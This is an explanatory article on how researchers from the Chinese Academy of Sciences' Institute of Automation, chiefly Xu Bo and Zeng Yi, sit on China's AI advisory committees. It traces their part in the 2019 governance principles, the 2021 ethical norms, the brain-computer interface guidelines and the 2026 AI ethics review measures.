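# CASIA researchers in China's national AI governance committees and standards bodies

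## Which CASIA researchers advise the Chinese state on AI, and through which bodies?

The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) is a state research institute in Beijing that specialises in artificial intelligence (AI). Some of its researchers sit on national bodies that advise the Chinese government on AI policy, ethics and technical standards. Only two are publicly documented as advising on policy or ethics. Xu Bo, who has served as the institute's president, joined a committee on AI strategy in 2017. Zeng Yi, who works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics, joined a committee on AI governance in 2019. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) set up both committees.

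### The institute

CASIA dates from 1956 and belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), the state academy that runs many of China's research institutes. (CAS also has a separate Institute of Automation in Shenyang.) CASIA's fields include pattern recognition, machine learning, computer vision, speech and language processing, robots and chips. Its 2023 accounts, *2023年度部门决算*, list CAS as its supervising department. CASIA therefore answers to CAS, not directly to the ministries whose committees its researchers join.

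The state pays for much of CASIA's work. In 2023 the institute took in 1,260.2 million yuan, of which 582.5 million, or 46%, came directly from the central budget. Most of the rest was income the accounts class as coming from professional activities, some of which is also public research money, including 110.8 million yuan listed under the key research and development programme and 77.6 million under the natural science fund. MOST also approves state key laboratories, a status that Chinese institutes compete for. In January 2025 it approved one for brain cognition and brain-inspired AI, which brings together groups from CASIA and other parts of the academy, according to Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology's *State Key Laboratory of Brain Cognition and Brain-inspired Intelligence Technology* (2026).

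CAS is not junior to the ministries, and one of its vice presidents, Wu Zhaohui, holds ministerial rank, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Leadership*. Its Academic Divisions organise its elected members to advise on science policy, and in CASAD's *History* they describe themselves as the state's highest advisory body on science and technology. CAS scientists therefore have more than one way to advise the government, and a list of ministry committees will miss some of that advice. In March 2025, Wang Huning, chairman of China's national political advisory body, and other leaders of that body came to CASIA on a study visit, according to the home page of the institute (中国科学院自动化研究所). The visit is a sign of CASIA's standing, but not evidence that it influences policy.

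### Committees that advise, ministries that decide

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world-leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) led the work on the plan and held a meeting on 15 November 2017 to start carrying it out. Two bodies came out of that meeting, according to Chinese government and press reports reviewed by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They were a Promotion Office, with representatives of 15 ministries and commissions, and the New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee, with 27 scientists, professors and company executives.

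An expert committee can make recommendations and publish texts under its own name, but it cannot issue rules or spend money as the ministries in the Promotion Office can. Its texts have no legal force unless a ministry, the State Council or the legislature takes them up.

The eight governance principles of June 2019 are the best-known product of any of these committees. Their full text, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), ends with the name of the expert committee and the date, and no ministry signed it. Zhang (2019), in *New principles in place for future AI growth*, described them for China Daily as a framework for scientists and lawmakers, meaning something lawmakers could use but not yet law. By contrast, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and other departments issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI work, dated 2 April 2026, in their own names and with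 numbered articles, as the machine translation in b2fxxx's *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026) shows. A committee member may well have contributed to such measures, but a committee seat alone doesn't establish that.

### Xu Bo and the Strategic Advisory Committee

Wang Zhigang, who was about to become minister of science and technology, announced the Strategic Advisory Committee at the November 2017 meeting. Wang said it would advise on "major deployments" in the development of AI. Min Wanli, a member from industry, told a Chinese business newspaper that month that the job was to give the government professional, strategic guidance, above all on the AI industry. Neither man mentioned ethics or safety in the remarks that CSET reports, and the committee appears to have been a body for promoting AI from the start.

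Its membership fits that reading. Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering headed it, and 16 other members were academicians of that academy or of CAS, the highest honour in Chinese science. Five came from industry. Two were professors, including Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University who later chaired the governance committee. The remaining three, including Xu Bo, had the title of researcher, which is equivalent to professor in Chinese research institutes.

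The 2017 list gives Xu's title only as researcher, so it is unclear whether he already ran CASIA when he took the seat. *Bo Xu*, an undated biography from the University of Science and Technology of China, lists him as president of CASIA. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2023) called him chief of the institute when he unveiled version 2.0 of its large AI model, Zidongtaichu, in Shanghai on 16 June 2023. That news item is more than three years old and no later dated confirmation has come to light, so it is uncertain whether he is still president.

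In 2023, Xu sat on a committee that advises on AI plans and projects while running CASIA, which is partly funded by state AI projects. The director of such an institute knows what the research costs and where it is stuck, which is presumably why a ministry would want his advice, but he also has an interest in what the committee recommends. There is no evidence that Xu's seat brought CASIA any money, and many of the committee's 27 members were senior figures in rival institutions, so several would have had a similar interest. Still, his dual role is a reason to be wary of treating his advice as disinterested.

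There is little record of what the committee did, or of what Xu did as a member, though his membership is well documented. Besides the launch, CSET found press reports of only one event that the whole committee attended, a work conference of the Promotion Office on 15 February 2019. Its summary includes no report or recommendation from the committee or from Xu.

### The Governance Expert Committee

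The second committee, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, is smaller but has left a larger record. English-language reports often call it the National Governance Committee. MOST created it in early 2019. New America's *Translation* (2019), which introduced the committee to English readers, dates its creation to March, citing its chairman, Xue Lan. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives February.

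Xue described the committee's task as researching policy recommendations for AI governance and identifying areas for international cooperation, both of which are advisory. TechNode (2019) described it as a committee operating under MOST, which is more accurate than Liu's phrase "the AI branch of the Chinese government". Liu's phrase greatly overstates the role of seven experts from universities, a research academy and two companies.

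The seven members in June 2019 were:

- Xue Lan, Tsinghua University (chairman)
- Li Renhan, Shanghai University
- Huang Tiejun, Peking University
- Gao Qiqi, East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Zhou Bowen, JD.com, an online retailer
- Yin Qi, Megvii Technology, a company known for face recognition

Zeng was the only member from CAS. New America gives his affiliation as the academy as a whole, but China Economic Review's *China issues AI governance principles*, which summarises a report by the state news agency Xinhua, places him at the Institute of Automation. The roster does not show whether MOST wanted somebody from CASIA, somebody from CAS, or Zeng in particular. Only Xue appears on the lists of both committees, so CASIA's links to AI strategy and to AI governance ran through different people from the beginning.

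The committee quickly produced a set of principles. By May 2019 the minister was telling the public that it was drafting them, and it released them on 17 June. A set of ethical norms followed in September 2021, available in English as CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*.

No committee roster from after 2019 has been found, nor has any meeting or publication from 2025 or 2026. The remaining evidence comes from biographies. Schwarzman College's *薛 澜*, an undated Tsinghua staff page, lists Xue as the committee's chairman, while Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Lan Xue*, also undated, lists him as its director. A conference biography from April 2025, SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), still lists Zeng as on the committee. At least one affiliation on the 2019 roster is out of date. By July 2026 Gao Qiqi was a professor at Fudan University, according to 全球人工智能创新治理中心's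 *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (2026), a report on global AI governance to which he contributed. It is unknown whether he kept his committee seat when he moved.

In July 2026, a television interview with Xue, 看看新闻Knews' *锚点｜世界人工智能大会，将给世界带来什么？* (2026), introduced him with a reference to China's AI ethics norms and governance principles. In August he discussed technical red lines for self-improving AI in 第一财经's *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026), and in November he spoke about AI governance after the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, in 21世纪经济报道's *专访薛澜：AI治理是全球公共产品* (2026). The interviewers in August and November introduced him by his Tsinghua posts, without mentioning the committee.

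The committee was active from 2019 to 2021, and a member still claimed his seat in April 2025, but its current status is unknown. It could have lapsed, or it could just as well still meet without announcing it, since the press reported only one full meeting of the Strategic Advisory Committee after its launch. An omission from a television introduction is weak evidence either way.

### Zeng Yi and the seats on record

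Zeng is a professor at CASIA, where he directs the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab. The lab tries to understand and simulate the cognitive brain at several scales and to build AI systems based on what it learns. According to the lab's *Yi Zeng*, he also founded the institute's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance and holds other posts in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, including a professorship in its university's School of Humanities. Outside CASIA, he is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI).

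The fullest list of Zeng's advisory work is on his own laboratory's website. It has about twenty entries, many of them international, including expert groups of the United Nations, UNESCO and the World Health Organization. The table below lists only the entries for bodies within China that deal with AI policy or ethics, plus Xu's seat. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* repeats two of Zeng's entries, but such organisations usually print what the person sends them, so it is not counted as independent confirmation in the table.

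| Holder and seat | Parent ministry or body | Years | Source | Only the member's own biography? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu Bo, member, Strategic Advisory Committee | MOST | From 2017; end not known | CSET | No |
| Zeng Yi, member, Governance Expert Committee | MOST | From 2019 | New America; Liu | No for 2019; yes for later years |
| Zeng Yi, invited expert, Research Center for Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development | MOST | From 2018 | Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab | Yes |
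| Zeng Yi, board member, AI Ethics Subcommittee | National Science and Technology Ethics Committee | From 2020 | Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab; Responsible AI UK | Yes |
| Zeng Yi, consultation expert, National Commission for UNESCO | No ministry given | From 2020 | Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab | Yes |
| Zeng Yi, chair, committee on information technology and AI within the academy's ethics committee | CAS | From 2021 | Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab | Yes |
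| Zeng Yi, deputy chair, Committee on AI Governance and Trustworthiness | Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body | From 2021 | Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab | Yes |

Five of the seven rows rely on Zeng's own account. That is no reason to disbelieve them, since they are specific claims about named bodies that a colleague could easily contradict, and outside sources support him where they exist, as with the Governance Expert Committee. The dates are less certain. His list gives end dates for some posts, such as an advisory post at Cambridge from 2018 to 2021, so where it gives none, he is probably claiming to still hold the post. But the web page could easily be out of date, and nobody else has published an end or renewal date for any of these appointments.

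The rows also differ a good deal in importance. A seat on a seven-member committee that writes national principles carries more weight than being one of an unstated number of experts invited by a research centre, and the industry alliance is not a state committee. Zeng holds the positions in six of the seven rows, so CASIA's representation on policy and ethics depends mostly on him and could end if he left the institute.

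## What do the 2019 principles and 2021 norms say, and what did CASIA contribute?

Zeng's seat on the Governance Expert Committee matters mainly because of two short documents, the Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI (the 2019 Principles) and the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI of 25 September 2021 (the 2021 Norms). The Principles set out eight broad aims. The Norms contain 25 articles and turn some of those aims into duties for people who manage, build, sell or use AI. Zeng's own research centre lists him as an author of both, but no public record shows which parts he wrote.

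### The eight principles of 2019

Drafting the Principles was the committee's main job for 2019, according to the official Chinese announcement. The committee collected suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and consulted outside parties. The announcement also says the Promotion Office set up the committee, so formally the committee came from a multi-ministry body, not from MOST alone.

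Five of the principles cover familiar ground:

- Harmony and friendliness: AI should serve human well-being and conform to human values.
- Fairness and justice: developers should remove bias from data, algorithms and products.
- Inclusion and sharing: AI should help the environment, poorer regions and disadvantaged groups, and nobody should monopolise data or platforms.
- Respect for privacy: people should have a right to know and to choose, and better ways to withdraw permission to use their data.
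- Open collaboration: disciplines, sectors and countries should work together on AI governance.

"Safe and controllable" is the principle closest to technical AI safety. (The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security.) The committee wanted AI systems to become steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and gradually to become auditable and traceable. It set no required level or deadline and named no one to judge progress. Such principles were hard to put into practice, partly for technical reasons. In *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, Wu, Huang and Gong (2020) surveyed methods for doing so, including safety testing and mathematical verification, and judged them too immature for widespread commercial use. Huang Tiejun, one of the three, was on the committee.

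Under "shared responsibility", developers, users and others should obey the law, show self-discipline and warn people about possible risks. The committee also called for an accountability mechanism to clarify who is responsible for what, but did not assign those responsibilities itself. The principle therefore doesn't settle whether the manufacturer or the driver is responsible if a self-driving car hits somebody.

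"Agile governance" means adapting the rules as the technology changes, and finding and resolving risks while AI development continues. It applies to the whole life cycle of a product. The principle ends with a call for continuing research into the potential risks of more advanced AI, so that AI keeps developing in a direction that benefits humanity. The committee did not name those risks, but in a July 2026 interview translated by Pekingnology (2026), its chairman, Xue Lan, called loss of control the most concerning type of AI risk and said that humanity must keep ultimate control of AI systems.

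### The norms of 2021

Under Article 2 of the Chinese text, the 2021 Norms cover people and organisations that manage, research and develop, supply or use AI. "Management" includes making policy, regulations and technical standards, so it covers officials, and "use" includes buying or operating an AI product.

Under Article 3's six basic requirements, everyone should advance human welfare, promote fairness, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen accountability and improve their ethical literacy. The accountability clause goes further than the 2019 version by making humans ultimately responsible, which rules out blaming the machine, but it does not specify which humans are responsible. The ethical literacy clause warns against both underestimating and exaggerating ethical risks. It has no counterpart among the eight 2019 principles, though the 2019 text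 does mention AI education.

The 18 specific requirements then follow, one per article:

| Activity | Articles | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 5–9 | Govern in an agile way; set an example; exercise power properly; guard against risks; be inclusive and open |
| Research and development | 10–13 | Exercise self-discipline; improve data quality; make systems safer and more transparent; avoid bias and discrimination |
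| Supply | 14–17 | Respect market rules; control quality; protect users' rights; prepare for emergencies |
| Use | 18–22 | Use AI for good; avoid misuse; never use it illegally or maliciously; report problems; learn to use it competently |

The supply articles are the most concrete. Suppliers must tell users when a product uses AI, label what it can and cannot do, and make it easy to switch the AI off. They must not sell products that fall short of quality standards, and they should prepare emergency procedures and plans for compensating losses. Most of the research articles instead call for developers to improve things or restrain themselves. Article 10, for example, calls for them to review their own work and not engage in unethical research, but does not specify what kinds of research are unethical.

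The Norms have no direct equivalent of the 2019 call to study more advanced AI. Under Article 8, managers should assess the potential risks of AI development, monitor them and build an early-warning system. Those risks could include ones from future systems, but the article doesn't mention them.

Three articles deal with implementation. The committee interprets the Norms and guides their use. Government departments, companies, universities and others may write more detailed rules based on them. The Norms took effect on publication and are to be revised as needed. AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an entry in a database of AI governance documents, labels the text as proposed but not yet enacted. That label is misleading because the text was final and already in effect, though it had no legal force.

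### From controllability to a right to refuse

To see what changed between the two texts, suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients see a doctor first.

The 2019 Principles call on developers to keep making their AI systems more controllable, but this gives no definite benefit to a patient who distrusts such a system. The Principles mention a right to choose only in the principle on privacy.

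Article 3 of the Norms is much more exact. People may choose whether to accept an AI service, and may at any time leave an interaction with AI or suspend an AI system's operation, so that AI always stays under human control. Article 16 supports the first two rights by requiring suppliers to disclose the AI and offer a simple way to opt out. On paper, at least, our patient could therefore refuse to be ranked by the system.

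An ordinary patient who refuses an AI service might have no other way to be seen, because the Norms require alternatives only for vulnerable groups and "special groups", and only as needed. The right to suspend the system is even harder to apply. The Norms give this right to "humans", and if that meant any individual patient, one person could halt a service that all the others depend on. The committee presumably had operators or regulators in mind, and under Article 17 suppliers should be ready to help "relevant parties" intervene. But the article does not identify those parties, and the committee set no test for whether a system is under human control.

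English readers may also get a stronger impression of this right than Chinese readers do. CSET translates the key verb, *zhongzhi*, as "terminate", but it means "suspend", which allows for switching the system back on. The version from Zeng's centre uses "suspend", but it says AI must remain under "meaningful human control", where the Chinese has only "human control".

### What Zeng and CASIA contributed

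The best evidence that Zeng helped write the texts is a set of statements that probably all originated with him. *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications*, a list on the website of the AI ethics centre he directs, calls him "one of the main authors" of the 2019 Principles and "one of the authors" of the 2021 Norms. His Cambridge profile calls him one of the main drafters of the Principles. Jia (2020), introducing an interview with Zeng in *National Science Review*, wrote that Zeng jointly led the drafting.

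These accounts agree, and they are plausible because the committee was small and Zeng had already studied the subject. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, December 2018), he and two CASIA colleagues compared AI principles from research institutes, governments and companies, so he came to the drafting with a good knowledge of what others had written. His centre also claims a smaller role for him in the Norms than in the Principles, which is somewhat reassuring because someone inflating his record would have little reason to make that distinction. However, no other member has published an account of the drafting, and nobody has linked a particular clause to Zeng.

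The evidence that CASIA contributed as an institution is weaker. Neither text mentions the institute, and other people also gave input. According to New America, the investor and AI scientist Kai-Fu Lee sent written recommendations to the committee's first meeting.

Zeng's role in explaining the texts is much better documented. On the day the Principles came out, he told Zhang (2019), in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*, that many AI scientists and engineers lacked the training to judge the long-term social effects of their work, and that more education was the key to carrying out "the principles we issued today". He also discussed them on the CGTN programme The Point, according to a notice on CASIA's website. CASIA reposted the English text from China Daily. In late September 2021, Zeng's centre announced the Norms to English readers in *The Ethical Norms for the New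 Generation Artificial Intelligence, China*.

Some of Zeng's explanations go beyond the texts. In the 2020 interview he called fairness and justice the most critical principle in the 2019 document, which does not rank its principles. He also said the document particularly emphasised the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals. The English version mentions these goals in its opening paragraph, but the Chinese original refers only to sustainable development in general. Zeng ran a project on AI and the same goals, so he may have helped prepare the English version, though its translator is anonymous. Similarly, "meaningful human control" reappears in *China responsible on AI ethical governance* (Zeng, 2022), an article for China Daily. Foreign readers who rely on English versions of the two documents may therefore mistake some of Zeng's emphasis for the committee's.

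### The Beijing AI Principles

Zeng's role is clear in one Chinese text from the same months, the Beijing AI Principles. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), where Zeng headed the ethics centre, released them on 25 May 2019, about three weeks before the national principles. *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, the full text on the website of Zeng's centre, names him as lead drafter, and TechNode independently called him one of the key authors. CASIA endorsed the document, and Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) lists the institute among the bodies that jointly unveiled it, along with Peking University, Tsinghua University and an industry league.

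The Beijing text has 15 points, divided among research and development, use, and governance. Like the 2019 Principles, it invokes a community of common destiny for humanity, opposes data and platform monopolies, calls for ways to withdraw permission to use data, applies to the whole life cycle of AI, and ends by addressing future risks.

The two texts describe those risks differently. Zeng's Beijing text names artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities) and superintelligence, whereas the national text refers only to "more advanced" AI. The Beijing text also urges caution about AI applications that could greatly affect jobs and warns against a "malicious AI race", neither of which is in the national text. The national committee gave more attention to regional gaps and industrial upgrading, and made privacy a separate principle. There is no evidence that Zeng asked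 the committee to name superintelligence.

In some respects the Beijing text is closer to the 2021 Norms. It sorts duties by activity, as the Norms do, and calls for education and more detailed guidelines in particular fields. It also calls for mechanisms to revoke services as well as data, a step towards the later right to leave an interaction with AI.

These similarities suggest that Zeng may have had some influence, but they are weaker evidence because other Chinese documents share them. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* compared the Beijing text and the 2019 Principles with a pledge by an industry alliance, and found that all three included diversity and inclusivity, and openness and sharing, in addition to five principles common around the world. The Beijing text's earlier publication is also weak evidence, because the national committee was already drafting in May 2019 and ideas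 could have passed in either direction. In the 2020 interview, Zeng himself presented the Beijing text as part of the city's work on the national principles.

### Comparison with the European Union

In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) compared the 2019 Principles with seven requirements written by an expert group for the European Union. They found that both cover much the same topics, including fairness, privacy, safety and transparency. In their view, though, the Chinese text is meant to guide developers towards the good of society, while the European one is meant to protect individuals from specific harms. They traced this difference to Confucian and Enlightenment traditions. They also argued that privacy means different things in the two systems, because the Chinese guidelines restrict companies and malicious actors while the state keeps full access to data.

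The broad contrast is fair, since the Chinese text consists largely of things to promote and improve, but some of the evidence for it appears only in the English translation. Fung and Etienne contrasted a European demand that AI "must be fair" with a Chinese one to eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". That qualifier is missing from the Chinese original, which calls for eliminating bias through better technology and management. Fung and Etienne also wrote that the Chinese approach does not start from what AI might become, which is hard to reconcile with the text's closing call to study the risks of more advanced AI.

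Fung and Etienne's comparison predates the 2021 Norms, which narrow the gap between the Chinese and EU guidance. The EU group's list includes human agency and oversight, which has no separate heading in the 2019 Principles, but Article 3 of the Norms covers something similar. Under Article 7, those who exercise power over AI must respect privacy and must not abuse that power, so the Chinese guidance is no longer aimed only at companies and criminals. Fung and Etienne also noted that Europeans should be able to contest an AI system's decision and seek redress. The Norms provide for suppliers' compensation plans and a duty to respond to feedback, but no way to appeal.

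### Norms without penalties

The main criticism of the Norms is that nothing happens to people who ignore them. CSET pointed out that the text does not specify how it will be enforced or mention punishments. Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, called the ministry's approach the lightest of three then competing within the Chinese government, because it relied on companies and researchers to supervise themselves. He thought this could undermine its impact at a time when the state was becoming more hands-on with technology companies. Zeng took a similar view. He wanted more self-regulation, but told *National Science Review* that top-down design and execution by the government were also essential.

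One reply is that strict rules can come too early. *Algorithmic Governance for Explainability* (2023) treats Article 12 of the Norms, on transparency, as part of a "soft governance framework", and warns that overly rigid demands for explainable AI could hold back the technology. Another reply is that texts like these help shape later binding rules. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) argues that the 2019 Principles indirectly influence the legislative agenda by framing AI as a tool for social harmony and common prosperity.

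That second reply is plausible, but the clearest early test does not support it well. China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms give users a right to turn recommendations off, which resembles the right in the Norms to refuse an AI service. But the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published the draft rules on 27 August 2021, a month before the Norms appeared. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the rules mainly to the Communist Party's worries about news apps from 2017 onwards, with later additions in response to public anger over the treatment of delivery workers.

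In 2026 the state put legal force behind several of the committee's themes. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January require AI ethics standards, risk monitoring and safety assessments, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026). Ethics review measures issued that April cover supervision and legal responsibility, according to Digital Watch's *China sets trial ethics rules for AI science and technology activities*. The vocabulary has also lasted. A newer guideline reported by China Daily lists "controllability and trustworthiness" and "agile co-governance" among its principles. It is much less certain that the state acted because of the committee, since governments and companies around the world were using similar language by then.

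## What part does CASIA play in ethics review and safety guidance?

CASIA researchers also advise the state through China's science ethics system, which covers research on people and animals as well as technologies, such as AI, that could harm the public. The link is again Zeng Yi, who lists a seat on the national subcommittee for AI ethics and chairs a panel on information technology and AI within CAS's own ethics committee. CASIA must also follow the system's rules, including trial measures on AI ethics review that have applied to its research since spring 2026. CAS is one of the ten bodies that issued those measures. Zeng does most of his work on the dangers of much more advanced AI through an institute outside CASIA.

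### The national and academy ethics committees

The National Science and Technology Ethics Committee is at the top of the system. It answers to a Communist Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, according to CSET's introduction to the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024). Its role is advisory. Under the general ethics review rules, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (MOST and nine other bodies, 2023), MOST supervises science ethics nationally and should hear the committee's professional and academic advice on important matters, but is not obliged to follow it.

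The committee has separate subcommittees for AI and the life sciences. No membership list for the AI Ethics Subcommittee has been found, so it is unknown whether anyone else from CASIA sits on it.

CAS's ethics committee has more direct power, though only within the academy. CAS's Party leadership group (2022) set out the committee's duties in *关于加强科技伦理治理的实施意见（试行）*, trial rules on science ethics. The committee registers the ethics committees of CAS institutes, hears appeals from researchers who dispute their decisions, and has experts recheck approvals of high-risk projects. It can also give an institute a deadline to fix problems. CAS may have revised these rules since.

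The role of Zeng's panel is less clear. The 2022 rules don't mention specialist panels, so his may review cases or only give advice. The Chinese Academy of Sciences says the full committee holds a general assembly every two years, so smaller groups presumably do much of the work in between.

### Guidelines for brain-computer interfaces

The AI Ethics Subcommittee's guidelines on brain-computer interfaces are a good test of how much can be known about CASIA's contribution. These devices record brain activity, use machine learning to infer what a person intends, and turn that into commands for a machine. The subcommittee dated its text December 2023, and MOST published it on 2 February 2024. In a cover note to the Chinese original, *脑机接口研究伦理指引*, MOST (2024) offered the guidelines to research institutions and scientists "for reference", so they are not binding, although they restate some legal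 duties that are.

Their six principles begin with health and well-being, which means research should do no harm and should aim to help people. Researchers should also respect participants' dignity and choices, ensure fair access to the technology, control risks throughout a project, and disclose information accurately. The last principle combines support for innovation with strict regulation. It allows trials of new devices for life-threatening rare diseases with no other effective treatment, if patients give fully informed consent.

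The guidelines also distinguish between restoring lost abilities and enhancing normal ones. For example, a headset that reads brain signals through the scalp is restorative if a paralysed patient uses it to move a cursor. The subcommittee wanted most research to be restorative. Researchers studying this use would need ethics approval and the patient's written consent, and the patient could leave the study at any time.

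If the company instead tests the headset on healthy pupils to help them concentrate, the research is augmentative. The guidelines call for stricter ethical evaluation of research that affects children's developing brains, and for tight control over uses in education and other competitive areas. They do not rule out such research, and the Chinese text encourages it "to a certain extent" where regulation is strict and the benefits are clear. CSET's translation omits the word for "encourage".

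Under one clause, researchers should avoid letting augmentative devices replace or weaken human judgement until the devices have proved better than humans and won social consensus. This seems to leave open the possibility of handing some decisions to them later, whereas the 2021 Norms call for AI to remain under human control at all times.

Neither the Chinese text nor the translation names any drafters, so how much CASIA contributed cannot be determined. Zeng studies brain-inspired AI, so he would have been an obvious person to ask. But much of the text deals with surgery, infection and blood clots, so people with medical knowledge probably wrote or checked large parts of it.

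The references don't support a link either. The subcommittee listed ten Chinese official documents, including laws, and three American ones, but not the 2019 Principles or the 2021 Norms. Like the 2019 Principles, the guidelines call for systems to be transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, but these were common terms by 2023.

Binding rules already covered some of the riskiest work. The 2023 review rules, in force from 1 December that year, require outside experts to recheck clinical research that uses invasive brain-computer interfaces to treat neurological or psychiatric disease.

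### The 2026 measures on AI ethics review

In August 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft rules specifically for AI, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025). The final version, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), is dated 20 March 2026, and the ministry released it in early April. CAS is among the issuing bodies of both versions, as SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) confirms for the final one. Organisations must comply with the measures, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a guideline.

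The measures apply to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. Article 9 refers back to the 2023 rules, which require an organisation to set up an ethics committee only if its AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas. An organisation without a suitable committee can hire an outside service centre. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) slightly overstates the requirement by reporting that all universities, research institutions and companies developing AI must set up committees. The final requirement is still firmer than the draft's, which applied only to organisations with the means to set up a committee.

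Before a project starts, its leader must submit a plan, a risk assessment and a written promise to follow ethical requirements. At least five committee members must attend the review meeting, and between them they must cover AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. They look at six areas:

| Area | What the committee considers |
|---|---|
| Human well-being | Scientific and social value; whether the benefits justify the risks |
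| Fairness | Choice of training data; steps to prevent bias and exploitation by algorithms |
| Controllability | Robustness in extreme conditions; users' ability to intervene; monitoring and emergency plans |
| Transparency | Disclosure of the system's purpose, logic and risks; efforts to make it explainable |
| Accountability | Records that let others trace what happened; staff qualifications |
| Privacy | Protection of private data during collection, storage and use |

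The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, reject it, or ask for changes before reviewing it again. It usually checks approved projects at least once a year.

Privacy had no heading of its own in the draft's review list. Another change weakened the measures, because the draft required applicants to assess the risks of intended use, misuse and abuse, while the final version mentions only the expected applications. A committee can still ask about misuse, but an applicant no longer has to raise it. This omission is serious for powerful AI because a model designed for harmless research may also help someone carry out a cyberattack.

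Some projects also need a review by outside experts. They involve developing:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The 2023 list already included all of these, in the same words. At least five experts check whether the organisation's own review followed the rules and reached a reasonable conclusion, and two-thirds of them must agree on the result. The organisation's committee then makes the final decision based on their opinion, and normally reviews the project every six months.

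None of these categories refers to general-purpose AI as such, or to dangerous abilities like helping to design weapons. A developer of a popular chatbot would probably need expert review because the chatbot could influence public opinion. However, Article 26 lets developers skip this review if regulators already register or approve the work under other rules, such as those for generative AI, and check its ethics in the process. MIIT's science and technology department (2026), in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展*, defended this exemption as reducing the burden on companies. The exemption avoids duplication, but it could also mean that some of the most widely used models never go before an outside ethics panel.

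The measures rely on existing laws for penalties rather than creating their own, as SESEC notes. Under Article 32, these are the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The 2023 rules add some detail, listing breaches such as starting work without approval, obtaining approval by deception and going beyond what a committee approved. Offenders may have to pay for damage they cause and may face prosecution for crimes. These consequences give the measures much more force than the 2021 Norms.

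It is early to judge how well the ethics reviews work. In May 2026 MIIT launched a pilot programme for AI ethics review in provincial-level regions that host national pilot zones for AI industry, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The ministry was still looking for practical ways to run the reviews.

### What CASIA must do

CASIA clearly falls under the measures. The issuing bodies addressed their notice to CAS's affiliated units, among others, as the machine translation in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) shows. CASIA must therefore have its ethically risky AI projects reviewed before they begin.

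The academy's 2022 rules also require CASIA to register its ethics committee with CAS, renew the registration every three years and report on the committee's work each January. An institute without a registered committee cannot take on projects in ethically sensitive areas. That restriction may worry CASIA more than a fine would, since so much of its income comes from publicly funded research. No membership list for CASIA's committee has been found.

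Suppose a CASIA team wants to build a language model that could sway public opinion, and no exemption applies. The team first applies to CASIA's ethics committee. If the project passes this first review, CASIA must request an expert review from its supervising department rather than the city of Beijing, because it belongs to a central state body. That department is presumably CAS, whose 2022 rules already made its own ethics committee responsible for arranging such reviews. CASIA's committee then makes the final decision in light of the experts' opinion.

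CAS therefore helped to issue the rules, supervises their use within the academy and runs the institute whose work is under review. That gives it relevant expertise but also a reason to be lenient. Zeng, a CASIA professor who chairs the academy's panel on AI, is in a similar position. The 2023 rules require reviewing experts to declare direct interests and follow recusal requirements, which should keep him out of decisions on his own projects. No public record of a case shows how this works in practice.

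There is also no evidence that CASIA or Zeng helped draft the measures. CAS is named on the document, but that could reflect the work of its headquarters or any of its institutes, which span the natural sciences.

### Beijing-AISI and the risks of advanced AI

Zeng also works on the safety of AI that could become far more capable than people. He directs the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, according to Responsible AI UK. Superalignment means making AI that is much smarter than humans act in line with human values. The documented link between CASIA and Beijing-AISI is that Zeng, a CASIA professor, heads Beijing-AISI. SCAI lists the two posts separately, and neither biography describes Beijing-AISI as part of CASIA.

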